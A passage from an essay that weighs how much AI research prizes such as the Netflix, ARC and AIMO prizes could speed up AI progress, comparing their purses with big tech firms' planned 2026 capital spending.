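|---|---|---|
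| Training compute, about 2010 | Watson and AlexNet came one to two years later | Graphics processors, deeper networks |
| Largest training runs, late 2015 | AlphaGo's public match came months later | Large companies' budgets |
| Capability index, April 2024 | ChatGPT came 17 months earlier | Larger models, training in reasoning |

Of the demonstrations, only ChatGPT came before a break in the trend that it might explain. However, trends like these could not reveal a saving of a few weeks, so they are evidence against very large effects but provide little evidence about small ones.

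### A purse against the industry's spending

A prize now has to compete with an industry that spends hundreds of billions of dollars a year. Tom's Hardware (2026), in *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*, reported that the four companies planned to increase their capital spending by 77 per cent, from $410 billion in 2025 to $725 billion in 2026, or about $1 million every 44 seconds.

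| Prize | Money on offer | Equivalent spending time for the four companies |
|---|---|---|
| Netflix Prize | $1 million | 44 seconds |
| ARC Prize 2026 | $2 million | 1 minute 27 seconds |
| AIMO Prize grand prize | $5 million | 3 minutes 38 seconds |

If entrants spend ten times the purse, the top of the range that Kudymowa and colleagues thought likely for a large prize, a $1 million prize attracts $10 million of spending. If all of that were additional and stayed in AI permanently, it would raise the four companies' spending by 0.0014 per cent. At fivefold growth, the formula gives a saving of four and a half minutes.

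The comparison is slightly unfair to prizes, because the companies' budgets cover warehouses and ordinary cloud computing as well as AI, and much of the AI equipment serves customers instead of research. Even if only a tenth of the money went into developing better models, the saving would be about 45 minutes.

Prizes were once much larger relative to their fields. When DARPA offered $1 million for a desert race in 2004, few companies were paying for work on driverless cars, and one loudspeaker manufacturer could change the industry by entering the race. The same sum offered today for a better language model would be small compared with the salaries of the people already working on one.

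A small prize could still save a noticeable amount of time if it produced a method that every developer used. If computing power grows fivefold a year, a method that let all developers get 10 per cent more out of the same computing power would save about three weeks. But if someone else would have found the method a year later, the prize would save time only if general AI arrived within that year.
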